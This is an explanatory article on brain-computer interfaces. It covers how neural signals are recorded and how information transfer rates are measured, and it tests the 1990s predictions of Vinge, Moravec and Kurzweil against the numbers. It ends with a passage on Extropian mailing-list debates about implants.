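# Brain-computer interfaces as 1990s futurists and early neuroprosthetics researchers saw them

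## How brains and machines exchange signals, and how the rate is measured

A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals between the brain and a machine without using muscles or the senses. In the 1990s most BCIs carried signals only from the brain to the machine. A paralyzed person moved a cursor or picked a letter by changing the electrical activity of their brain. BCIs are a type of neuroprosthesis, a device that replaces a lost function by recording from the nervous system or stimulating it. The first neuroprosthesis to reach large numbers of patients was the cochlear implant, which gives deaf people usable hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with electric current.

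In the 1990s, futurists, including transhumanists (people who favour using technology to exceed human biological limits), expected healthy people to connect their brains to computers at high speed. Some hoped this would let humans keep pace with intelligent machines. Medical researchers wanted to give paralyzed people a way to communicate. In *Brain–Computer Interface Technology*, Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2000) counted no more than six active research groups in 1995 and more than 20 by the end of the decade, and they expected progress to be gradual and laborious. Self-experimenters put devices into their own bodies to see what would happen. The best known was Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had a chip put in his arm.

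### Spikes and electrodes

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike begins when the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold. Sodium ions rush in, potassium ions then flow out, and the spike is over in about two milliseconds. Inside the cell the voltage swings by tens of millivolts, but an electrode just outside picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts (millionths of a volt), according to the review *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*.

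A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies in when and how often the neuron fires. *Brain-Controlled Interfaces* (Schwartz, Cui and colleagues, 2006) describes a neuron that fired most when a monkey reached downward and towards its own body. A decoder, the algorithm that turns recorded brain activity into a command, counts the spikes of many such neurons in slices of 10 to 20 milliseconds and uses the counts to estimate where a cursor or a robot arm should go.

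The signal an electrode picks up depends mainly on its distance from the neurons. The scalp lies two to three centimetres above the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the signal from a single neuron weakens with the square of the distance. A spike that measures 300 microvolts a tenth of a millimetre from the cell is therefore about 40,000 times weaker two centimetres away, far too faint to detect. Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), detects only the synchronized activity of very large numbers of neurons. Schwartz and colleagues put the minimum at about six square centimetres of cortex, and estimate that a person steering a device with EEG must modulate at least 100 million neurons together. Tissue and distance also filter out high frequencies, leaving little signal above 70 cycles per second.

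People can still control a machine with the brain signals that remain. One method uses a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second over the brain areas that control movement. The rhythm weakens when a person moves or imagines moving, and a computer can translate its strength into the position of a cursor. Another method flashes letters on a screen one at a time. About 300 milliseconds after the letter the user wants flashes, a peak appears in the EEG, and the computer types that letter.

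Electrodes on the surface of the brain, beneath the skull, avoid much of the signal loss. Each averages over roughly half a centimetre of cortex, compared with three centimetres for a scalp electrode, and the useful signal extends to about 200 cycles per second. Implanting them requires surgery. When Schwartz and colleagues wrote, nearly all BCI research with them relied on epilepsy patients, who had them in place for a week or two while doctors looked for the source of their seizures.

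Recording the spikes of individual neurons separately requires fine electrodes inside the cortex, within a few tenths of a millimetre of the cells. These electrodes give the most detailed signal but also cause the most problems. The brain moves against wires fixed to the skull, the tissue around them can become inflamed, and typically only about half of the implanted wires yield a neuron worth recording. Even so, some arrays in laboratory animals worked for more than five years.

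### Recording and stimulation

Wolpaw and colleagues described a BCI as a new output channel and using it as a skill, comparable to learning a movement. They rejected the wire-tapping analogy often found in popular accounts, in which engineers listen in on the brain and read off what a person wants. As the user watches the cursor, the brain adjusts its activity to improve the result. This depends on plasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience. The decoder adjusts as well, so the two adapt to each other, and either can hold the other back.

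Electrical activity from muscles can be much stronger at the scalp than activity from the brain, so a device may appear to respond to thought when it is responding to facial muscles. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026) tested a commercial headband that picks up both muscle and brain signals. Its users clicked by tensing the jaw and moved the pointer with the forehead and eyes, so most of what it does is not brain-computer communication under the definition above.

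Engineers who record from the brain have to find an intention in a noisy signal. Stimulation sends signals the other way, from machine to brain, and the engineer has to produce a pattern of spikes that the brain can make sense of, which is much harder than making neurons fire. In 1800 Alessandro Volta stimulated his own hearing without conveying any information. *Neuro-electronic Technology in Medicine and Beyond* (Ward, 2000), an engineering dissertation, recounts that he put electrodes in his ears, connected them to a battery of perhaps 50 volts, and heard something like a thick liquid boiling.

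One obstacle to sending signals into the brain is that current spreads through tissue, so two neighbouring electrodes may excite overlapping groups of neurons. When this happens, which is called crosstalk, two channels (contacts that an engineer can drive separately) do not give the user two distinct sensations. Another obstacle is that the brain has to fit the new activity into what it already does. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a device may disturb many neural states at once without creating a stable perception, let alone a piece of knowledge. Being able to decode hand movements well does not give an engineer a method for putting a picture or a fact into the cortex.

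### The information transfer rate

BCIs differ in the signals they use, the tasks they serve and the training they require, which makes them hard to compare. In 1999 the field held its first international meeting, near Albany, New York, and the report that followed in 2000 recommended a common measure: the information transfer rate, the useful information a link carries per unit of time. Its unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a system that offers N choices and selects the intended one with probability P, the information per choice is:

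B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information in a perfect choice: 1 bit for two options, 5 bits for 32. The other two terms are negative whenever errors occur, and together they subtract the doubt that errors leave about what the user wanted. With two choices the sum works out as follows:

- At 90% accuracy, B = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits.
- At 80% accuracy, B = 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.28 bits.
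- At 50% accuracy, B = 0, since tossing a coin would do as well.

Several systems of the time allowed about 12 choices a minute. At that pace, a two-choice system conveys 6.4 bits a minute at 90% accuracy and 3.3 at 80%, so raising accuracy by ten percentage points nearly doubles the rate. Adding options can easily fail to increase the rate if accuracy falls. A four-choice system at 65% accuracy conveys about 0.51 bits per choice, slightly less than a two-choice system at 90%.

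The formula is exact only if all choices are equally likely, accuracy is the same for each, and errors fall evenly on the wrong options. Letters in ordinary writing are not equally likely, but researchers still use the formula for spelling devices. *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, a 2025 paper, applies it to a set of 36 characters.

The formula also leaves out how people correct mistakes, which Nagel and Spüler (2019), in *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, consider a serious omission. A person who types a wrong letter has to delete it and try again. At 50% accuracy the text never gets longer, but the formula still gives about 1.5 bits per selection for a screen of 32 letters. Correct letters per minute is the safer measure for spelling.

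Baranauskas (2014), in *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, illustrates the effect of a low rate with a wheelchair that has to stop in an emergency. The command "stop" needs only one bit, but typical scalp systems carried 0.25 to 0.5 bits per second, so sending it would take two to four seconds. In that time, a chair moving at half a metre per second would roll one to two metres.

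### Familiar rates for comparison

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rates of everyday activities, which provide a scale for comparison. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. By the same arithmetic, speech at 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

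Most people type more slowly. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that the majority of its 168,000 participants typed 30 to 60 words a minute. In *How do people type on mobile devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues measured an average of 36.2 words a minute on phones. The table converts both figures to bit rates using Zheng and Meister's value of 1 bit per character.

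| Activity | Bits per second | Bits per minute | Source of the speed or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice BCI, 90% accurate, 12 choices a minute | 0.11 | 6.4 | Worked example above |
| Typing on a phone, average | 3 | 180 | Palin and colleagues |
| Typing on a keyboard, most people | 2.5–5 | 150–300 | Aalto University |
| Pointing and clicking with a mouse | 5–6 | 310–360 | Pino and colleagues |
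| Typing on a keyboard, expert | 10 | 600 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 13 | 800 | Zheng and Meister |

These figures are only good for comparing orders of magnitude. The rate for the mouse is calculated from the size and distance of targets on a screen, while the rate for text is calculated differently. Estimates for speech also vary with the method. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organization, gives about 39 bits per second for all 17 languages studied, based on 5 to 8 bits per syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second. Zheng and Meister's figure of 1 bit per character leaves out most of what a reader could guess from the preceding text, and the syllable method leaves out less. By either estimate, speech conveys information much faster than the BCIs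 of 1999, which reached at most 25 bits per minute.

### Raw data and useful information

Much larger numbers appear in discussions of brain implants, but they usually measure the raw data a device records, not the information its user conveys. The implant company Neuralink states that its device generates about 200 million bits per second, which is the product of 1,024 electrodes, 20,000 measurements per second from each, and 10 bits per measurement. Those bits record voltages, including noise, the activity of neurons unrelated to the task, and repeated recordings of the same event. The device would produce them at the same rate if the user were asleep.

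The implant's radio transmits about 1 million bits per second, so the device must compress its data about 200-fold before sending it. The compressed stream is still 100,000 times the output of an expert typist. Using more power to send more data is difficult because the power becomes heat. *Neural telemetry breakthrough*, from the Belgian research centre imec, notes that even a small rise in temperature can damage neurons irreversibly.

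Jiang separates three quantities that are often lumped together as "bandwidth": the capacity of the interface, the neural states that a decoder can tell apart, and what a person selects and confirms as a message. Nagel and Spüler measured the last two in an experiment. Volunteers looked at a square that flickered between black and white in a random pattern, 60 times a second, while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response. A neural network later reconstructed the pattern from the recordings well enough to extract an average of 701 bits a minute. When volunteers chose among 32 flickering targets, as on a keyboard, the same method yielded 183 bits a minute.

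The gap arises because the keyboard limits the rate. One choice among 32 carries at most 5 bits, and each choice took 1.5 seconds including a pause, so no decoder could exceed 200 bits a minute with it. The best volunteer's brain signals yielded 1,262 bits a minute and the worst volunteer's 364, but with the keyboard they reached 200 and 153. The 701 bits measured how well the decoder worked. They came from a random pattern that a computer generated and the volunteers' eyes and brains passed on, so they included nothing the volunteers were expressing.

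More electrodes can still help, but with diminishing returns. Jiang argues that reliably recovering even a slow message may require a great deal of raw data, because the relevant activity is faint and spread across many cells. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a single cortical neuron can in principle transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the expert typist, so ten independent neurons could transmit 100. Baranauskas found in 2014 that implants recording from dozens of neurons typically achieved only 1 to 2 bits per second, and that performance did not improve dramatically beyond the first 40 to 100 neurons. Neurons in the movement areas tend to fire together, so each additional one partly repeats the others, and he thought researchers did not yet understand well enough what those neurons encode. Decoders have improved since then, but an implant's channel count is still a poor predictor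 of how fast its user can communicate.

### Restoring a function and adding a new one

The value of a given rate depends on how else the user can communicate. Someone who is locked-in (awake and aware, but almost completely paralyzed and unable to speak) may have no other way to answer a question, and 25 bits a minute can restore contact with other people. An expert typist already communicates at 24 times that rate. For a healthy user, an implant has to outperform hands and voice by enough to justify brain surgery. Zheng and Meister apply this test to patients too. They argue that most paralyzed people can hear and speak, so dictation is a simpler interface for them than an implant.

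Restoring a lost ability can also make use of what the brain already has. The auditory nerve leads to brain areas that process sound, and people who cannot move can still change their brain rhythms by imagining a movement. Engineers can connect to these systems, which evolution and experience have built, and they know what success would look like. A new ability has no such existing pathway. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of cortical activity from a pianist to another person. This would fail unless the pattern happened to match the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors, because the pianist spent years of practice tuning their own to work together. Stimulation might speed up that learning without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts, which depend less on the body, would be easier to write into the brain.

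In *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control* (2002), the medical researchers Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues thought that BCIs might one day give people without disabilities a control channel to supplement their hands and voice, or one for special circumstances. They had in mind signals going out of the brain.

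## The brain links that Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil wrote about links that would carry signals into and out of healthy brains at far higher rates than a paralyzed patient needs. Vinge taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Kurzweil was an inventor who published long lists of dated forecasts. Their predictions need different tests because Vinge stated data rates and obstacles, Moravec chose a site in the brain and counted its fibres, and Kurzweil named a year.

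### Vinge's data rates and the obstacles he named

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from artificial intelligence or from intelligence amplification, which means making people smarter with tools or interfaces. He thought amplification was probably much easier, because engineers could build on the existing human mind without first working out how to make one.

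Most of the projects Vinge proposed needed no surgery. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, network access away from the desk, and research on the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He estimated that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Direct links between brain and computer came last on his list. He wrote that they were an old dream of science fiction but that researchers had begun concrete work on them, and he gave no dates for them.

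He began with artificial limbs, an immediate commercial use for nerve-to-silicon transducers. Engineers could already make these devices, which convert signals between a nerve and a chip.

Vinge thought links into the brain itself were feasible if the data rate was low. Because people can learn to use an unfamiliar signal, he reasoned, surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking items from menus. Six years later, in 1999, the best BCIs reached 25 bits per minute, 1/240 of that rate.

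How many words 100 bits per second can carry depends on how Vinge counted bits. At 1 bit per character, the value that Zheng and Meister use for English text, the rate is 1,200 words a minute, far faster than anyone talks. At 8 bits per character, which is how computers commonly stored text, it is 150 words a minute, about the speed of speech. The second reading fits better with Vinge calling the rate low.

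Vinge proposed the optic nerve for a fast link, which he thought had the potential for about 1 million bits per second. He did not explain this figure, but it is reasonable. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) writes that the nerve has a million fibres, each carrying about ten results a second from its own patch of the retina. At one bit per result, that makes 10 million bits per second. Vinge's figure is a tenth of this, which would be about right if electrodes reached one fibre in ten, or if neighbouring fibres carried largely the same information.

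Neuralink's radio also sends about 1 million bits per second, but those are compressed voltage measurements from the brain. Vinge was writing about signals sent into the brain, which would have to interpret them as images.

He expected this to be difficult because engineers would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". With a slow link, the brain can learn what a handful of arbitrary signals mean. But an image is spread over hundreds of thousands of fibres, each representing a particular feature at a particular place, so signals sent down the wrong fibres would scramble the picture.

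Even a perfect connection to the optic nerve would be of little use to someone who can see. The retina already uses the nerve, so the implant would replace or disturb the eye's signals. The user would see computer images, which a screen can show without surgery. To give people more than their eyes do, the link would have to add a channel to those the brain already has. Vinge wrote that this makes the problem "vastly more intractable", and that sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

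Vinge suggested putting the electrode grid in place while the embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain might grow connections to it. He proposed experiments on animal embryos that would give the developing brain access to complex simulated neural structures. He expected no gains in intelligence in the first years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with additional senses and interesting intellectual abilities.

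This is a large concession, because the grid was the only fast link that Vinge thought might add to human abilities, and nobody alive in 1993 could benefit from one that has to be in place before birth. A child born with one after a decade or two of animal experiments would barely have grown up by 2030, the latest date by which Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge also had doubts about the safety of amplifying human intelligence, and some transhumanists doubted that such links made sense at all. Moravec was more hopeful.

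### Moravec's computer in the corpus callosum

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, was certain that intelligent machines would overtake people in every area. He thought people would miss all the interesting developments unless they could "keep up, personally and intimately, with the technologies of thought". In *After Life* he described the alternative as a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". He offered several ways to avoid this. In one, a robot surgeon replaces the brain with a computer simulation, piece by piece. He took another from Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which hackers wear machines that read and induce brain waves. The proposal that belongs most clearly to the history of BCIs became known to readers through *Mind Children* (1988), but he had already set it out in the 1986 essay.

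Moravec's proposed link involves the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy and, to their surprise, seemed to do no harm, but careful tests found a deficit. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not with the left, because the half of the brain that handles language could no longer send information to the half that controls the left hand. Moravec took this as evidence that the callosum is the main channel between the halves, with fibres running to every part of the cortex on both sides.

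Moravec proposed cutting the corpus callosum and connecting both severed ends to an external computer. At first the computer would pass the signals across and monitor them. It would learn to model what each half of the brain was doing, and after a while it would insert messages of its own. According to Platt's magazine profile of Moravec, *Superhumanism*, the computer might help with hard mathematics, contribute new ideas and even give friendly advice. As the brain failed with age, the computer would take over the lost functions until the whole mind ran on it. Moravec's link was therefore a stage in moving a person out of the brain. He said the plan depended on scientists understanding the brain well enough to program the computer.

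The scenario avoids the difficulty that troubled Vinge most, because the callosum already connects to nearly all of the cortex and no new pathway is needed. The evidence from epilepsy surgery supports the scenario less than Moravec supposed. If patients can do almost everything with the callosum cut, each half of the brain must do most of its work without it. A computer that monitored only the callosum would receive only the signals passing between the halves and would have to infer the rest of their activity. Moravec also suggested that each half can request information or action from the other but cannot demand it, and by the same reasoning either half could ignore the computer's requests.

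The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990. He complained mainly that Moravec did not make clear which parts of the book were established fact and which were wild speculation. He also attacked the operation with the robot surgeon, in which the patient presses a button to compare each piece of brain with its simulation and should feel no difference. Penrose pointed out that people might well not notice losing a small part of their brain, and that as the surgeon removed more, less of the person would remain to notice anything.

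His objection applies equally to a computer that gradually takes over from inside the callosum. The epilepsy patients are a real example, since their loss went unnoticed until researchers devised special tests for it. A person's report of feeling no different after such a procedure is therefore not proof that nothing is missing.

### The fiction of 1993

Moravec returned to the callosum in two works of 1993, both at least partly fiction. In *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), a magazine article he wrote with the science fiction novelist Frederik Pohl, the reader is a dying patient 20 to 50 years in the future. This time the surgeons expose the callosum instead of cutting it, and computer experts then slide a fine comb between its fibres. The comb has 100,000 tines with 100,000 contacts on each, or 10 billion contacts for half a billion fibres, which is 20 per fibre. The operation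 takes about eight hours.

Afterwards the patient wears a computer built into a helmet. It supplies baseball statistics, recipes and 50 years of company accounts as if they were the patient's own memories. It also learns the patient's tastes, friendships and past, so that it can carry on when the body dies.

Pohl and Moravec called this science fiction and admitted "some pretty daunting technical problems". The callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, so surgeons might need to make further connections. Nerve impulses are partly chemical, so joining nerves to wires would require an interface, and nobody could say what form it would take. They warned readers not to count on the procedure by 2001, but thought it a good bet that something like it would exist within the next few generations of computers.

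The other work, *An Invasive Approach to High-Bandwidth Neural-Electronic Interfaces*, is a mock scientific paper laid out like a journal article from 1971. Its three invented authors report that they enabled a squirrel monkey to play chess and read. Moravec published it with invented e-mails and an invented timeline as *Mental Augmentation* (1993), which Carnegie Mellon's publication list describes as fictional. Someone who finds the paper by itself could mistake it for a report of a real experiment, since it includes surgical details and a count of animals.

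In the chess experiment Moravec imagined, a comb in the monkey's callosum picks up the signals by which the animal recognizes each piece on the board. A chess program uses them to reconstruct the position and choose a move. The computer then triggers the monkey's response to food and directs it at the right piece, so the monkey grabs the piece. The computer draws the monkey's attention to the target square, and once the piece is there, it removes the attraction and the monkey lets go. To stop the monkey knocking over other pieces, the computer adds an aversion to them. A mild version of the monkey's fear of predators keeps it quiet between moves.

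In this story the program chooses the chess moves, and the monkey sees the board and moves the pieces. The monkey doesn't come to understand the game; it just feels a sudden urge to reach for a piece, such as a bishop. It has more freedom in the reading experiment, where the computer looks up strings of letters in a dictionary and feeds the monkey the signals for whatever they name, and the monkey learns to choose containers by their labels. This difference in control matters for any proposal to join people to more capable machines.

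Both depend on a computer that did not exist. The laboratory in the mock paper has a machine that performs ten trillion operations per second. *After Life* gives this speed as Moravec's estimate for the whole human brain, and as 10,000 times that of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the late 1980s.

In the invented e-mails, one correspondent proposes growing the interface with a virus on an implanted chip. The virus would cause nearby cells to form new brain tissue, which would connect to the callosum and compress its signals. The other replies that genes alone are not enough, because growing tissue takes almost half the information it needs from the structures already around it. In the timeline, the first test comes in 2005 and gives a chimpanzee the equivalent of a human IQ of 190 for two months, until it dies of a brain tumour. Vinge's embryo experiments were also an attempt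 to have the connections form biologically. Both men apparently doubted that surgeons could attach electrodes to enough of the right cells in a fully developed brain.

### Testing the callosum estimate

The mock paper contains the calculation that made the callosum look so promising. It is fiction, but Moravec and Pohl used the same fibre count in their magazine article, and the arithmetic can be checked like any other:

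500 million fibres × 10 spikes per second = 5 billion spikes per second

The paper compares this with "a few kilohertz" (a few thousand signals per second) for all the senses together, and concludes that the callosum has about a million times their bandwidth.

Moravec measured the callosum and the senses differently, which makes the senses look too slow. For the callosum, he counted every spike on every fibre. His figure for the senses is so low that it can only be an estimate of useful information. His own numbers for the optic nerve in *After Life* give 10 million signals per second for one eye and 20 million for two. Measured the same way, the callosum carries 250 times as much as the eyes, rather than a million times as much.

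Moravec's fibre count is also too high, by a factor of up to 2.5, which is a small error for a rough estimate. *Microstructurally Informed Subject-Specific Parcellation of the Corpus Callosum using Axonal Water Fraction*, a brain-imaging study, puts the count at more than 200 million. Using 200 million reduces the total to about 2 billion spikes per second and the advantage over both eyes to a factor of 100.

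The figures for the monkey are harder to defend. The mock paper gives the squirrel monkey a nervous system one two-hundredth the size of a human's and a callosum of fewer than 10,000 fibres. Dividing the human count of 500 million fibres by 200 gives 2.5 million. Fibre counts need not shrink exactly in proportion to brain size, but a 250-fold discrepancy suggests that Moravec chose the lower number so that the story's comb, with 200,000 contacts, could reach every fibre.

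A larger uncertainty is whether each spike can count as an independent bit. For a single fibre, the assumption is modest. Suppose a fibre fires ten times a second at random, and divide the second into 100 slots of 10 milliseconds. The chance of a spike in any slot is then 0.1, and the information per slot is:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Over 100 slots, this makes 47 bits per second, or nearly 5 bits per spike. A neuron would reach this upper limit only if every spike's timing carried information and noise never moved a spike into the wrong slot. Zheng and Meister's estimate for a cortical neuron is much lower, at about 10 bits per second, or about one bit per spike at ten spikes a second.

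Moravec's calculation becomes unreliable when he multiplies by the number of fibres, because this is correct only if each fibre's signal is independent of the others'. If 100 fibres always fired together, recording all of them would yield no more information than recording one. Real neurons fall between these extremes, as Baranauskas found in the movement areas, where neurons carry overlapping information. That result does not apply directly to the callosum, whose fibres come from all over the cortex and probably vary more, but it does show that a total obtained by multiplication can be far too high.

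Moravec evidently saw this. One of his invented correspondents supposes that a suitable interface could compress the callosal traffic and save 99% of the communication. He cites no measurement, but the figure gives a sense of how quickly the total falls:

| Link and assumption | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Callosum, 500 million fibres, every spike an independent bit | 5 billion |
| Callosum, 200 million fibres, every spike an independent bit | 2 billion |
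| Callosum, 200 million fibres, 99% of the traffic redundant | 20 million |
| One optic nerve, from Moravec's 1989 figures, one bit per result | 10 million |
| One optic nerve, Vinge's figure | 1 million |
| Expert typist | 10 |

With the last correction, the callosum carries no more than the two optic nerves do by Moravec's own count. It would still have an advantage over the optic nerve as a site for a link, because its fibres connect to areas for movement, hearing, language and planning as well as vision. However, all the figures higher than the typist's describe traffic inside the nervous system, and do not show how much a person could deliberately send to a machine or take in from one.

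Recent anatomy also suggests a limit on what a computer could learn from callosal traffic. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* compares a count of callosal fibres under the electron microscope with the pathways visible in brain scans, and uses the ratio to estimate how many fibres link other parts of the cortex. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, describe the resulting number of fibres linking most areas of the human cortex as astoundingly small. If long-distance connections are so sparse, much of what a cortical area does probably stays within it and its neighbours, where a computer monitoring the callosum would miss it.

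The comb in Moravec's mock paper is also too coarse to record most callosal fibres separately. Its tines stand ten micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports median diameters of 0.5 to 0.6 micrometres for callosal fibres in two human brains, so each gap has room for 16 to 20 typical fibres side by side, or fewer once their insulating sheaths are included. Contacts on the tines would touch the nearest fibres and pick up the rest only as a mixture, so even with 20 contacts per fibre, most fibres would have none beside them. Moving the tines closer together would leave less space for the fibres, which the surgeon has to push aside without damaging them.

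The idea of an artificial callosum persisted after the 1990s. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered artificial connections between two or more human brains. These might improve communication or, at the extreme, merge several minds into one.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For 2029, he predicted that engineers would have perfected direct neural pathways for "high-bandwidth connection to the human brain". He expected implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning to be coming into use at the same time. Unlike Vinge, he did not give a bit rate for what he meant by high bandwidth.

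He pointed to two precedents already in use, cochlear implants and deep-brain electrodes that reduced tremor in people with Parkinson's disease. Both showed that a person can live with electronics connected to the nervous system and benefit from them. They are weaker precedents for a fast link. The Parkinson's implant delivers a steady train of pulses that changes how a brain circuit behaves but gives the patient no information. The cochlear implant does convey information, but over a nerve that evolved for hearing. Neither adds a new channel, the step Vinge had singled out as much harder.

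Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the capacity and price-performance of information technologies improve exponentially and predictably, even through wars and recessions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) cites the growth of computing power since the 1890 American census as evidence. He applies the law only to information technologies. Razors, for example, have gone from one blade to two to four, but he says nobody should expect them to reach eight.

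The forecast for 2029 therefore depends on whether a brain link counts as information technology. Its chips and decoders clearly do, but surgery and the reaction of living tissue to an electrode look more like the razor. Kurzweil says that understanding of the brain does improve exponentially, and as evidence he cites the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data on the brain, which he says double every year. But understanding may not grow as fast as the data. The first obstacle Vinge named was that researchers did not know in detail how the visual system is organized, and a sharper scan removes that obstacle only if someone can work out from it what the connections do.

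Kurzweil preferred to reach the brain with nanobots, robots small enough to travel through its capillaries. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he described billions of them stationed near neurons, detecting and triggering spikes without the skull being opened. No such nanobots exist. If they did, they would solve Vinge's problem of placing electrodes precisely, since capillaries pass close to almost every neuron, but engineers would still need to know which neurons to stimulate to produce a memory or an idea.

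Kurzweil's forecasting record is a reason to take the date seriously, though he compiled the best-known version of it himself. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counts the first two groups, 127 of the 147, as successes and reports a success rate of 86%.

The score depends on generous rules. Kurzweil classed predictions as essentially correct if they seemed likely to come true within a few years, because he had dated them by decade. He also defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing to a few military and commercial products, since he had not claimed that they would be common. Under the first rule, a fast brain link that arrived in the early 2030s would still count as essentially correct. The second would be harder to apply to the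 2029 entry, because "perfected" implies more than a prototype.

The predictions he was scoring for 2009 also differed from predictions about implants, because many concerned portable computers, displays and software, which a company can launch within months. He gave the example of the translating telephone. None was on sale in June 2009, but by December such programs were among the most popular applications for mobile phones. An implant has to go through animal experiments and clinical trials first, so a late start is much harder to make up.

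### Kurzweil's position in 2026

Kurzweil already speaks of a date slightly later than 2029. After Neuralink announced its first successful human trial, he said that implants for people who cannot communicate with their own bodies were still too slow. NAB Amplify, a website for broadcasters, quotes him as saying, "It needs to be faster than it is today." He believed that implants would be fast enough by the 2030s, and that people would then be able to connect their brains to AI in the cloud.

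Kurzweil still expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, according to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. His 1999 book predicted the fast brain link for the same year. If the link now comes in the 2030s, people will at first have to deal with human-level machines without it, and will then have to use it to catch up.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto, California. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he will advise on its products and on how AI and neural interfaces will develop together. At the announcement, Kurzweil said that devices such as smartphones slow people's access to the power of AI. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said.

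Subsense's approach resembles a simpler version of the nanobot route. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, much like an allergy spray. Once the particles reached the brain, a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or to read their activity. The method would need no surgery, and because the cap would control the particles, they would not need computers or motors as nanobots would. The hard part would be addressing particular particles among a great many from outside the skull and telling their signals apart.

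Subsense has raised $27 million and was still doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice, when Kurzweil joined. The cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. Oreskovic says the technology is years from being available, if it ever leaves the laboratory, and the company plans to offer it for medical use before any consumer product. For the 1999 forecast to come true by this route, Subsense would have to go from experiments on mice to a perfected human interface in about three years.

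## The argument over neural implants among transhumanists, 1993–2001

The Extropians, the best-known transhumanist group of the 1990s, held much of their debate on a public mailing list. Some members doubted that useful brain implants would come soon, and others doubted that healthy people would want them. Press coverage could make the group look united on the subject. A 1995 cover story in The Observer, a British newspaper, portrayed their leader, Max More, as suggesting that people would soon "be as gods", once their brain implants and robot bodies were working.

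### Hopes and laboratory work in 1993

*The Desire to Be Wired* (Branwyn, 1993), an article in Wired magazine, compared what enthusiasts wanted with what laboratories could do. People on computer bulletin boards volunteered as test subjects and hoped for memory chips or a direct line from the brain to computer networks. Researchers were working on hearing, sight and paralyzed limbs. Most of them thought fully implantable systems controlled by the user's brain were 10 to 20 years away (2003 to 2013), but Branwyn thought this estimate might be too cautious.

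The experiment that impressed Branwyn most came from Stanford University. Researchers cut a nerve in a rat's leg and placed a silicon chip full of tiny holes in the gap. As the nerve regrew, its fibres passed through the holes, where electrodes could record from them and stimulate them. Some chips worked for 13 months. Branwyn expected that within several decades such chips might connect nerves to artificial limbs and, by extension, to computers.

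He also raised objections that the Extropians repeated for years. The body attacks foreign objects, and researchers were still looking for materials that would neither poison it nor break down in it. Healthy people would have to pay for an expensive operation, then have another whenever a better model came out. He expected people to keep connecting to computers through their five senses for the near future.

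### Sandberg's obstacles

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist trained in computational neuroscience, often answered technical questions on the list. In October 1996 a member who hoped, with some friends, to connect an old heart monitor to a computer asked whether anyone had yet controlled a circuit with nerve impulses. In his reply, *Re: Neural Connections*, Sandberg (1996) described the most fashionable approach in the field at the time, the one used in the Stanford chip. He wrote that animal experiments were showing some results but that the work still had far to go.

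The following August, a truck driver on the list proposed running an optical fibre alongside a nerve to speed up a person's reflexes. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Variations on a theme*, replied that this might save a tenth of a second, but that slow muscles would limit the benefit. The spinal cord also processes signals on the way, so a fibre that bypassed it would have to replace that processing.

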